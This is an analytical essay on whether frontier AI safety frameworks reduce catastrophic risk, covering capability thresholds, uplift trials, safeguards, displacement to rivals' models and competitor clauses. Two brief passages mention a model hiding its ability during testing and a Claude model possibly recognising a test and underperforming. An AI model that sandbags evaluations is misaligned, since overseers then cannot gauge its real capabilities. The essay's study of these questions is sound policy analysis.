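# Do Frontier AI Safety Frameworks Lower Catastrophic Risk? The Evidence for the Causal Link

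## What safety frameworks promise, and what it means to ask whether they work

A frontier AI safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will identify, test for and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable models. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines catastrophic as at least 10,000 deaths or 100 billion dollars in economic costs, and acknowledges that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously or automate AI research. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Developers wrote the first frameworks voluntarily, but the European Union and California have since passed laws that refer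 to them.

A framework could be detailed and sincerely meant and still do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. The developer's tests might miss the dangerous ability, or its safeguards might stop only people who would have failed anyway. So it makes sense to ask what would happen if a developer did everything it promised, and what evidence there is for the answer.

### The parts of a framework

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Eleven of them cover biological or chemical weapons. Suppose, for example, that someone with a science degree but no experience of working with pathogens wants to make a biological weapon and asks a chatbot for help.

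A developer that worries about this person begins with a threat model, a step-by-step account of how an AI system could lead to the harm. Perhaps the chatbot would help most by explaining why an experiment keeps failing. The developer uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers extra protection once a model reaches it. In the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic set one such threshold at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and deploy such weapons. OpenAI wrote a similar threshold for novices but measured the help against the tools available in 2021. Help that a novice could get today from any rival's chatbot can therefore still count as a gain, though it would not if OpenAI measured it against today's tools.

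The developer then runs capability evaluations, which test whether a model has the ability in question. It might give the model questions written by biologists. It might also have novices attempt a task with and without the model to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with other available tools. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer has to add safeguards. It can train the model to refuse, filter out dangerous answers, monitor users, and tighten security to prevent theft of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Governance rules determine who sees the test results, who can delay a release, and who checks that the developer followed these steps.

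In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that over 100 experts guided and that came out in February 2026, the central promise goes by the name of an if-then commitment: if a model reaches the threshold, then the developer applies the safeguards. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, points to what this takes for granted. Developers use a level of ability as a proxy for a level of risk. There is an obvious reason to do so, since a developer can test what a model is able to do and cannot test how many people will misuse it, but the proxy needs defending. (Risk managers call a test score used in this way a key risk indicator, and a measure of a safeguard's strength, such as the share of attacks it stops, a key control indicator.)

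METR found that all twelve frameworks had safeguards on the use of models, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. Only nine contained capability thresholds, and only eight had conditions for halting development. Seven included a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. Without that, a low score may just mean that the testers did not try hard enough.

### From one policy to twelve

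METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework in September of that year. OpenAI followed in December, Google DeepMind in May 2024, and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, in July 2024.

Governments took up the idea at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, and four more joined later. According to Pistillo's summary, the signatories agreed to assess their models' risks, define thresholds at which those risks would be unacceptable without adequate measures, and identify and apply those measures. They had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish frameworks for doing this.

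By December 2025 twelve companies had published a frontier AI safety framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. More than half announced theirs during 2025, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) in *International AI Safety Report 2025*. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed six of the other eight signatories as not yet having published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the remaining two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

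The last full count was twelve, so the number in autumn 2026 may be higher. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine large developers and evidence up to June 2026, credits five of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) with publishing and updating fuller frameworks. It lists none for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), and recommends that Mistral publish a full one. Some of the world's most capable models therefore come from companies with no framework, so a framework at one company may not keep a dangerous ability out of reach.

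### What would make a framework credible

Alaga and colleagues proposed seven criteria on which outsiders could grade a framework from A to F. One of them, credibility, is how likely the framework would be to keep risk at an acceptable level if the developer followed it. To grade credibility, an outsider examines the evidence behind the developer's main choices of threat models, thresholds, tests and safeguards. Following the industry's usual practice earns no credit in itself. Alaga and colleagues suggest that the ideal framework might even bar a developer from training frontier models until someone can formally verify that they are safe, a rule no company follows.

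They break credibility down into three indicators. The first is causal pathways, which means the developer should be able to explain how each part of the framework helps keep risk acceptable, in consistent steps that rest on reasonable assumptions. For the would-be weapon maker, the pathway is roughly that tests detect the dangerous ability before release, safeguards then deny him the model's help, he cannot get equally good help elsewhere, and so he fails or gives up. Writing out the steps makes the weak spots easy to see. The third step, for example, is an assumption about other companies' models. If it is false, the result is displacement, where the developer blocks him but he gets the same help from another source.

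Alaga and colleagues' next indicator is empirical evidence for the pathway, from controlled experiments or relevant case studies. Peer-reviewed and replicated evidence counts for more. They expect that such evidence will often not exist yet, because frameworks are new and academic publishing is slow, and they warn that findings from other fields may not apply to AI.

That leaves expert opinion, meaning whether people who know AI safety or governance find the pathway credible. Alaga and colleagues rank this below empirical evidence. Experts may disagree, and those who agree may share a bias. Alaga and colleagues also treat agreement as a sign that a framework represents the state of the art, which in a young field may not be good enough. Experts who have never seen a safeguard tested against a determined attacker are reasoning from the same limited evidence as everybody else, so agreement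 among twenty of them is much weaker evidence than twenty independent observations. Their judgement still has value, since it may be the only evidence available where nobody has run an experiment.

Alaga and colleagues argue that safety frameworks need good evidence behind them because, without it, their commitments may be ineffective, misdirected or even counterproductive, and can also create a false sense of security. That false security could make a framework harmful even if each of its safeguards did a little good. A health ministry that believes chatbots no longer help with pathogens may delay funding checks on synthetic DNA orders, and a developer that trusts its filter may release a model it would otherwise have held back. If the filter is worse than they think, these decisions could leave the world at greater risk than if there had been no filter.

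### Lower risk, acceptable risk and kept promises

People who ask whether frameworks "work" can mean different things. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with no safeguards would create a 1 in 100 chance each year that somebody uses it to cause a biological catastrophe. The developer adds filters and monitoring, and the chance falls to 1 in 200.

The measures have lowered the risk. Whether they have lowered it to an acceptable level depends on the developer's risk tolerance, the most risk it is prepared to accept, which experiments on the filters cannot determine. If the tolerance is 1 in 1,000, the residual risk (what remains with the safeguards in place) is five times too high, even though every safeguard worked. If the developer quietly switches the filters off for a large customer, it has broken its promise, but we can't judge from that whether the promise was a good one.

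A framework can also keep risk acceptable without lowering it. A model too weak to help anyone make a weapon poses an acceptable risk even with no safeguards, so years without harm from such models are not evidence that the framework lowered risk.

The credibility criterion depends on how much risk is acceptable. Alaga and colleagues note that no universal standard settles this, so each developer decides for itself. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, want developers to state their risk tolerance as a probability and a severity. A developer that does not do so still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders cannot easily see what that level is or notice when it rises. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, frameworks typically lack the explicit quantitative risk thresholds that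 aviation and nuclear power use. For most frameworks, then, even excellent evidence could at best establish that the measures lower risk, and by how much, and someone else would have to judge whether that was enough. If a grader used the developer's own standard, almost any framework could count as credible, given a loose enough tolerance.

Developers may not keep their word. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found AI companies inconsistent in fulfilling earlier voluntary commitments. But whether developers keep their commitments is a separate question from whether those commitments reduce risk. It calls for different evidence, and Alaga and colleagues grade it under separate criteria. In 2025, for example, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models might help people create biological weapons.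 This is evidence that the three developers acted on their if-then commitments, but it doesn't show how many would-be attackers the safeguards would stop. Unless stated otherwise, the question from here on is whether risk falls, and falls far enough, if the developer does everything it promised.

### Why nobody can measure the effect directly

Fewer catastrophes would be the most convincing evidence, but catastrophes are rare with or without frameworks, so a period without one is weak evidence for either view. Using the same invented figures, a 1 in 100 risk each year leaves about a 90 per cent chance of ten years without a catastrophe, and a 1 in 200 risk leaves about 95 per cent. Ten such years would hardly help distinguish a framework that halves the risk from one that does nothing, and the oldest framework is only three years old.

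Stelling and colleagues doubt that AI developers can learn from accidents as other dangerous industries have, because some of the harms could be irreversible or global, and developers may not get a second chance.

There is also no control group. Companies choose whether to write a framework, whereas a drug trial assigns treatment at random. Several of the companies with the most detailed frameworks also build the most capable models, so a simple comparison would mix up the effect of the framework with the danger of the model. The groups also affect each other. If one company's filter turns an attacker away and he succeeds with a competitor's model, the filter will look effective in the comparison even though the world is no safer. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the variety among frameworks may in time reveal which approaches are most effective. That may be possible, but only for outcomes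 that are common enough to count and that don't shift from one company to another.

The frameworks are also hard to evaluate because they keep changing. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, four of which appeared between February and May 2026. Alaga and colleagues count regular updates in a framework's favour, but updates also mean that a finding about one version may not hold for the next. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally as dangerous thresholds approach, so any argument for those frameworks that relied on the old pledges needs redoing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the effectiveness of frameworks as uncertain, and notes that public information is scarce and that no standardised external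 audits exist.

Smaller events are easier to count than catastrophes. Attackers can try to get past a filter thousands of times in a week, and researchers can compare how novices perform a laboratory task with and without a model. But each test covers only one step between writing a threshold and preventing a catastrophe, so the case that a framework lowers catastrophic risk is still limited by the steps nobody has tested.

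## The causal chain from a written threshold to lower risk

For a written threshold to prevent a catastrophe, several things have to happen in order. A threat model has to describe a real route to harm, and the threshold has to specify the capability that makes that route possible. An evaluation has to detect the capability once a model has it. The developer then has to apply a safeguard, the safeguard has to stop some of the people who try to misuse the model, and those people must not succeed by other means. If any one step fails completely, the framework does almost nothing to reduce the risk from that route.

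### From a threat model to a blocked attempt

Developers build threat models mostly from expert judgement. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists expert surveys, workshops, forecasting studies, tabletop exercises and the history of comparable technologies among the usual methods. Analysts may start from a disaster and ask how a model could contribute to it, or start from something a model can do and ask who could abuse it. Either way, the threat models have to include the routes to disaster that carry most of the risk. The Forum concedes that developers have limited evidence, since they lack the historical precedents that older industries have.

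Analysts can easily miss a way that a model could cause harm. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of models that can take in very long texts. An analyst might consider only the biology a model learns in training, but a user can give the model a stack of papers and get help based on those. Campos and colleagues therefore want testers to look for new dangers without working from a fixed list. Stelling and colleagues found no commitment to a process for identifying new kinds of risk in any of the twelve frameworks.

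The threshold must be no higher than the capability level at which a model could enable a catastrophe. Meta, for instance, gives "PhD level proficiency in biology" as an ability that could enable a biological weapons scenario. If a much less proficient model can already help a would-be weapon maker find out why his experiment keeps failing, Meta's safeguards will come too late. Setting the threshold too low does less harm, since it mainly means spending money on safeguards for harmless models and refusing some legitimate users. This is a reason for the safety margins that Alaga and colleagues recommend, where a developer applies safeguards before a model reaches the threshold. A threshold that was right when it was written can also become wrong later. The same model may be more dangerous once criminals have learned to use such models or somebody has built better tools around them, so Campos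 and colleagues want developers to track changes in the outside world too.

To detect the ability, a developer might run an uplift test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) suggests having novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack. The test works only if the simulation resembles the real task and the testers get as much out of the model as an attacker would. Campos and colleagues add that developers should repeat their tests during training and after release, because new prompting methods and tools can make a finished model more capable. A model might also hide its ability during the test.

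Even a developer that keeps its promises can apply a suitable safeguard only if one exists. Campos and colleagues think few are available for the most serious risks, and they want a developer that lacks one to pause development until it has one. The safeguard also has to cover the way the harm would happen. A filter on a public chatbot is no use against someone who has stolen the weights. Most frameworks also leave room for judgement about whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI, for example, asks whether its "safeguards sufficiently minimize the associated risk", so it could follow its framework faithfully and still release a model with weak safeguards if it wrongly judged them sufficient.

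Once in place, the safeguard has to block people who would otherwise have caused harm. Researchers can measure how many attacks current safeguards stop, but it is much harder to find out what the blocked attackers do next.

### Thresholds in pairs

Campos and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates developers' risk management, borrow from nuclear power and aviation to connect these steps. Under their approach, the developer starts with its risk tolerance. Where severity is hard to quantify, they accept a described scenario with a probability attached, such as no more than a 10 per cent chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

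Nobody can measure that probability directly from day to day, so the developer translates it into a key risk indicator (KRI) and a key control indicator (KCI). The KRI is usually a test score. The KCI measures the safeguards, for example by the number of conversations each month in which users get past them. Each indicator has a threshold, and the two are paired, so if the model's test score reaches the KRI threshold, the safeguards must meet the KCI threshold. Campos and colleagues give a fictional example for cyberattacks. If a model scores 60 per cent on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, the developer must hold its security at level 3 on a published scale to keep the chance of causing 500 million dollars of economic damage below 1 per cent a year.

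Any two of risk tolerance, model capability and safeguards determine the third. If a developer's model becomes more capable and its risk tolerance stays the same, it needs stronger safeguards. If it cannot strengthen them, it has to limit the model's capabilities or acknowledge that it tolerates more risk. According to Campos and colleagues, safeguards are often fixed in practice, so capability is the main thing a developer can adjust.

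A risk model justifies the numbers 60 and 3 in the example. The analyst breaks the route to harm into steps and assigns a probability to each, with and without the safeguards. Nuclear engineers do this with event trees, which trace the consequences of an initial failure, and fault trees, which work back from an accident to its possible causes. AI developers lack the record of component failures that nuclear engineers have, so Campos and colleagues suggest structured surveys of experts. The experts might say, for instance, which hacking task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's odds of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. The developer then includes that task in the test, so that a pass indicates an estimated increase in real-world risk.

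This design is sensible, but so far it has mostly not been put into practice. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that links of this kind between capability and risk are still hard to establish, and Stelling and colleagues found no developer that demonstrates them for its own pairs of thresholds. Without the risk model, a developer can use a pair of thresholds only to decide when to act and how much to do, and has no reason to think that this amount is enough. Neither indicator measures displacement. A count of successful attacks on a filter, for example, leaves out what the people whose attacks failed did next, so the risk model needs an estimate of displacement from another source.

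### A formula for the whole chain

Suppose that the developer does everything it promised. The amount by which its framework lowers the yearly risk is then roughly:

reduction = R0 × d × e × (1 − s)

Here R0 is the yearly risk from the model with no safeguards, and d is the chance that the developer detects the dangerous ability in time. Safeguards block a share e of the harm, but a share s of that blocked harm happens anyway because attackers find help elsewhere. Threat models and thresholds have no variables of their own, but both affect the risk. If the developer overlooks a route to harm, the risk from that route is missing from R0 and is not reduced. If the threshold is too high, the developer does not act on the test result, which lowers d.

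In a hypothetical case, the unprotected risk is 1 per cent a year, the developer has a 90 per cent chance of detecting the ability, and the safeguards block 80 per cent of the harm. With no displacement, the framework removes 0.72 percentage points of risk and leaves 0.28 per cent. If displacement means that half of the blocked harm happens anyway, the framework removes only 0.36 points and leaves 0.64 per cent. If the developer's tolerance is 0.1 per cent, the remaining risk is almost three times too high in the first case and more than six times too high in the second.

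The table varies the inputs. All of its figures are hypothetical, and the unprotected risk is always 1 per cent a year.

| Chance of detection (d) | Share of harm blocked (e) | Share displaced (s) | Residual risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.64% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.28% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.57% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.46% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50% |
| 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.09% |

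Cutting the risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent means removing nine-tenths of it, which is hard when several imperfect steps must all succeed. If detecting the danger, blocking the harm and avoiding displacement are equally likely to succeed, each must succeed about 97 per cent of the time. If half of the blocked harm is displaced, even perfect tests and filters leave a risk of 0.5 per cent. In that situation, raising the share of harm the filter blocks from 0.8 to 0.95 removes another 0.07 percentage points of risk, whereas halving displacement would remove 0.18, but the filter is the part the developer controls.

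### When the numbers do not multiply

Multiplying averages like this is only correct if they vary independently of one another, and there are good reasons to expect that they don't.

If a developer releases ten models and its tests catch the danger in nine, d is 0.9. The model they miss may well be the worst, because it is dangerous in a way the testers had not seen before. If it carries a risk of 5.5 per cent a year and each of the others 0.5 per cent, the average unprotected risk is still 1 per cent. But with e at 0.8 and no displacement, the average residual risk is 0.64 per cent, while the formula gives 0.28 per cent. Displacing half of the blocked harm would raise the formula's result by the same amount.

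A similar problem affects e, because e is a share of harm and tests of safeguards tend to count attempts. A filter might stop 90 of 100 attempts but let through ten by trained microbiologists. If those ten account for most of the expected harm, the filter removes only a small part of the risk.

Using the displacement figure for attackers in general can also lead someone to underrate a filter. Beginners are probably the easiest people to block and the least able to set up a different model themselves. If so, displacement will be lower among the people a filter stops than among attackers in general.

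Alaga and colleagues recommend using several complementary safeguards, so that one can catch attacks that another misses. How much this helps depends on whether the safeguards miss the same attacks. Two filters that each miss 20 per cent of attacks will together miss only 4 per cent if their failures are independent. If both miss the same attacks, the second filter adds no protection and the pair still misses 20 per cent.

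### Displacement

A person refused by a chatbot can go back to textbooks, look for a human expert or try another company's chatbot. They can also download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights so that anyone can run it on their own hardware. The developer cannot monitor how people use their copies or take them back, and users can retrain a copy to stop refusing. Once a sufficiently capable open-weight model exists, other developers' safeguards can do less to stop people who are able to run it.

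That last condition is one of several that Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examine in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. They consider when misuse risk would stay the same if a developer lowered its safeguards to the level of a rival's equally capable model. Attackers would have to know that the rival's model can help them, which they may not if nobody has publicised its abilities. They would also have to be able to switch to it easily. Williams and colleagues think switching is usually easy but may be hard for someone moving from a hosted chatbot to an open-weight model, which takes computing power and some skill to set up. Finally, the two models together would have to be no more useful to an attacker than one. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely because models have different strengths. An attacker could use the unguarded model for the questions that the other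 one refuses and take everything else to whichever model is better at it.

These are judgements about how attackers behave, and Williams and colleagues offer no data on real attackers. Still, the judgements make it implausible that everyone a developer blocks gives up, or that everyone it blocks succeeds elsewhere. Someone who switches to a weaker model may also get only part of the help they wanted.

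A developer that counts only the harm from its own model will miss any harm displaced to other models. In the hypothetical case where half of the blocked harm is displaced, the total yearly risk is 0.64 per cent, of which 0.28 percentage points come through the developer's own model and 0.36 through other people's. The developer would report only the 0.28. Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems, so displaced harm still counts under their definition. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likewise reserves the term "risk mitigation" for measures that reduce the likelihood or severity of harm, and excludes transferring a risk, so a filter that only sent attackers to a rival would not qualify.

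A developer's baseline, the situation against which it measures the danger its model adds, can also account for displacement. Microsoft compares its models with the tools available now, including open-weight models. If R0 is the extra risk beyond what attackers can already get, it excludes displacement, and subtracting displacement again through s would count it twice. Anthropic's framework, as the Frontier Model Forum described it in June 2025, used a fixed 2023 baseline when assessing a model before safeguards. With a baseline like that, R0 includes help that a rival's model offers today, so s is needed to subtract it.

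A baseline that moves with the market allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose ten releases each add 0.05 percentage points of yearly risk to the existing level. Each would pass a limit of 0.1 points on added risk, but together they would add 0.5 points. A fixed baseline would reveal the increase. However, the Forum worries that fixed baselines could handicap a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and that developers could not maintain them for long without common standards.

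### Clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards

Several developers have accounted for displacement in their frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, the frameworks of at least six developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. This could lead a developer to lower its safeguards after a competitor releases a similarly capable model with weaker ones. Some of these developers have since revised their frameworks.

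OpenAI's clause, from April 2025, had the most conditions. OpenAI could lower its requirements if it could "rigorously confirm" that another developer had released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, and if doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would have to announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information showing that they were. Under Anthropic's clause, if a competitor had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might relax its own safeguards on the grounds that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small", and would press the US government to regulate. Its original 2023 policy had allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe.

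The other four were less explicit. In its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind allowed itself to adjust the security around a model if comparable public models had weaker security. Microsoft and Amazon measured what a model adds compared with other available tools. Meta counted a model as critical only if a threat scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, that wording means that if two companies released equally dangerous models, neither would count as critical, because an attacker could use either one.

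These clauses let a developer weaken its safeguards without breaking its promises. Even full adherence therefore doesn't guarantee a particular value of e, since the framework may permit a lower one.

There is a reasonable case for having them. Suppose that 95 per cent of the harm a developer blocks would happen anyway through a rival's model. With the same hypothetical figures as before, its safeguards then lower the yearly risk by only 0.036 percentage points. Meanwhile they cost money, delay releases and turn away legitimate researchers. A careful company that bears these costs alone may lose ground to a careless one, and the world gets very little in return. Williams and colleagues accept that the idea is intuitively reasonable, and they note that people occasionally argue this way in biosecurity: if several laboratories already work with a virus, one more adds relatively little risk.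 (Those laboratories are under strict regulation, though, and AI developers mostly are not.)

To use the argument safely, a developer has to establish that the competitor's model is as capable as its own, yet developers struggle to assess even their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. It also has to show that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, though rivals may keep some of them secret, and that relaxing its own would make little difference to total risk. Williams and colleagues point out that none of the frameworks explains how a developer would do any of this, and that a company under commercial pressure is likely to misjudge in its own favour. If the developer in the example believes that displacement is 95 per cent and it is really 70, removing the safeguards adds 0.216 percentage points of risk, which is six times what the developer expected and more than twice the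 tolerance of 0.1 per cent.

A competitor's model with similar capability and weaker safeguards would trigger Anthropic's or OpenAI's clause, but that doesn't establish how much displacement there is. A developer could learn more by also running its novice trial with the competitor's model. If the novices did just as well with that model, displacement would at least be possible, but the developer would still be guessing whether real attackers would know about the model and switch to it.

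The argument that people who want to misuse a model could turn to another one hardly works for some risks, such as loss of control. A second badly controlled model adds to the danger from the first. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing a loss of control, where a second such model could double the probability. A clause that covers every kind of threshold in a framework therefore applies an argument about misuse to risks it does not fit.

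Williams and colleagues also worry about what happens when many developers have such clauses. They write that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor has had more deaths. Where developers set their own rules, a single careless company could set the standard for all of them. This could reinforce itself, because each developer that relaxes its rules gives blocked attackers another place to go. That raises displacement for the developers that have not yet relaxed theirs and strengthens their case for doing so. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer would slow this process, but OpenAI's standard would still depend on that developer's.

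## Whether capability thresholds and tests track real danger

Developers decide which models need safeguards largely by testing them. A new model might score 20 points higher than its predecessor on a set of virology questions and pass the threshold for biological weapons. This raises the chance of catastrophe only if the model gives attackers better help than they could get before, that help leads more people to attempt an attack or more attempts to succeed, and a successful attack does catastrophic harm. Researchers have a great deal of evidence about scores, some about whether models give attackers better help, and very little about the later steps.

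### From test scores to uplift

AI models' scores on the Virology Capabilities Test have risen. The test covers practical knowledge that virologists usually pick up in the laboratory, and human experts score about 22 per cent on it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of about 30 per cent for GPT-4o (2024) and about 52 per cent for GPT-5.5 (April 2026).

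Models also help people with no expertise answer such questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with ordinary internet access got about 5 per cent of answers right across a set of biology benchmarks, while novices who also had language models got over 17 per cent. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The two groups did about equally well on only one test, which asked for long written answers about virology.

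All of this testing happens on a screen, but a biological attack also requires materials and practical skill. Anterola and colleagues divide such an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection. Current models help most with the early stages, where the obstacle is a lack of information, and much less with obtaining materials, preparing the weapon and delivering it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a novice has a 1 in 2 chance of getting the plan right and a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing the remaining stages. A model that guarantees a correct plan doubles the novice's chance of success, but only from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000. An uplift figure is therefore of little use for judging danger unless we also know how likely success was without the model.

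The protection from physical barriers may not last, though, and Anterola and colleagues regard it as something to monitor. They point out that an attacker who fails to get material by one route may have others, and that biological design tools and automated laboratories are starting to replace some of the skill that these stages require.

### A trial in a physical laboratory

The best evidence about hands-on work comes from a randomised trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt tasks that together imitate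 building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received no protocol or training on the equipment, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers, so the trial measured something close to how much the models help novices when no safeguards are in place.

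The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people with models completed all three (5.2 per cent), against five without (6.6 per cent). The difference is well within what chance would produce, but so few people succeeded in either group that the comparison is weak. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8 per cent would succeed without models and 40.4 per cent with them, and outside forecasters also overestimated success. With the success rates they got, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

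The model group did better on the less demanding outcomes. In the cell culture task, 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, and the model group finished about six days earlier. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the model group was ahead on 21 of them. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the result they had registered in advance. A modest benefit seems meaningfully more likely than none, but the trial does not establish one.

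The gap between the test scores and the laboratory results may partly arise because experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to notice a wrong answer. The models also often recommended incorrect sequences and materials in the DNA task. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

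The trial suggests that mid-2025 models are unlikely to have a very large effect for novices like these, such as a tenfold gain on a typical task, but it doesn't rule out a doubling. It is much weaker evidence about 2026 models. The newest models in the trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available only in its final weeks. Later models score higher and come with better tools, and people have had more practice using AI models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. But they also supplied a fully equipped laboratory, simplified some of the tasks, and didn't require participants to acquire materials or join the steps into one project, so a real novice would face obstacles that the participants did not.

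No trial of this size appears to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models. Later evidence is mostly about written plans. Anthropic compares protocols that experts produce with and without its models, and had set a twofold improvement as its warning level. According to Anterola and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 and Opus 4.5 scored 1.97, but Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and had no published confidence intervals, so the rise and the dip could both be noise. Opus 4.6 may also have recognised the test and underperformed. For Mythos Preview, from April 2026, Anthropic reported no plan that had both benefited greatly from the model and was likely to succeed.

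### Turning test scores into probabilities

Quantitative risk modelling is meant to cover the steps that experiments leave out. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the general method. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. For each kind, they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attempt. They do this first for a world without useful AI and then for attackers who have a model of a given ability.

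One of the nine covers criminal groups of about ten people who break into small companies, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. To estimate how many such groups exist, Murray and colleagues assumed that the three most active ransomware networks had 150 affiliates each and that five others had 50 each, for a total of 700. They assumed that roughly a third of these were groups of the right kind, which they rounded to 200, and that 40 per cent of those attack small companies, which leaves 80. Industry figures suggested that about 40 per cent both steal and encrypt data, and that 29 per cent get in through a software vulnerability. That left about ten groups, with a plausible range from one to 40.

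They estimated that a group could make about 150 attempts a year, while historical data gave a figure of 350, and they settled on 200. Ten groups making 200 attempts each would make 2,000 attempts a year. The total would be 75 at the low ends of both ranges and 20,000 at the high ends, although both values are unlikely to fall at the same extreme.

The model breaks an attack into tactics from a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics. It multiplies their probabilities of success, because the attack fails if any necessary tactic fails. Small improvements in several tactics can therefore make an attack much more likely to succeed. To use invented figures, an attack that needs five tactics, each with an 80 per cent chance of working, succeeds about 33 per cent of the time. If AI raises each chance to 90 per cent, the attack succeeds about 59 per cent of the time.

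To add AI to the model, Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, the second of which consists of real software vulnerabilities. They asked experts how each number in the model would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular benchmark task. Nine of the 43 experts they approached agreed to take part. For this one scenario, each expert gave 50 estimates, with ranges, and then revised them after a discussion. The researchers then sampled repeatedly from those ranges to produce a distribution of yearly losses.

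Nine experts could not do this for every scenario, so for the other eight the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, where they tried both methods, the human experts predicted much larger increases in risk than the simulated ones, sometimes more than ten times as large. The researchers estimated that AI of late 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in two. Murray and colleagues think the two decreases are partly due to the simulated experts, which tended to give overly narrow ranges.

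The baseline therefore mixes data with assumptions, and the estimated effect of AI comes entirely from judgement, mostly that of a language model. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) defends relying on experts at this stage, noting that nuclear regulators also use expert estimates. But Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They also assume that attackers have full use of the model and that defenders do not improve, so their figures describe risk before safeguards.

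I still think the exercise is worth doing, because it puts the guesses where others can argue with them.

 Someone who believes that there are 40 ransomware groups instead of ten can change that number and see the baseline risk quadruple.

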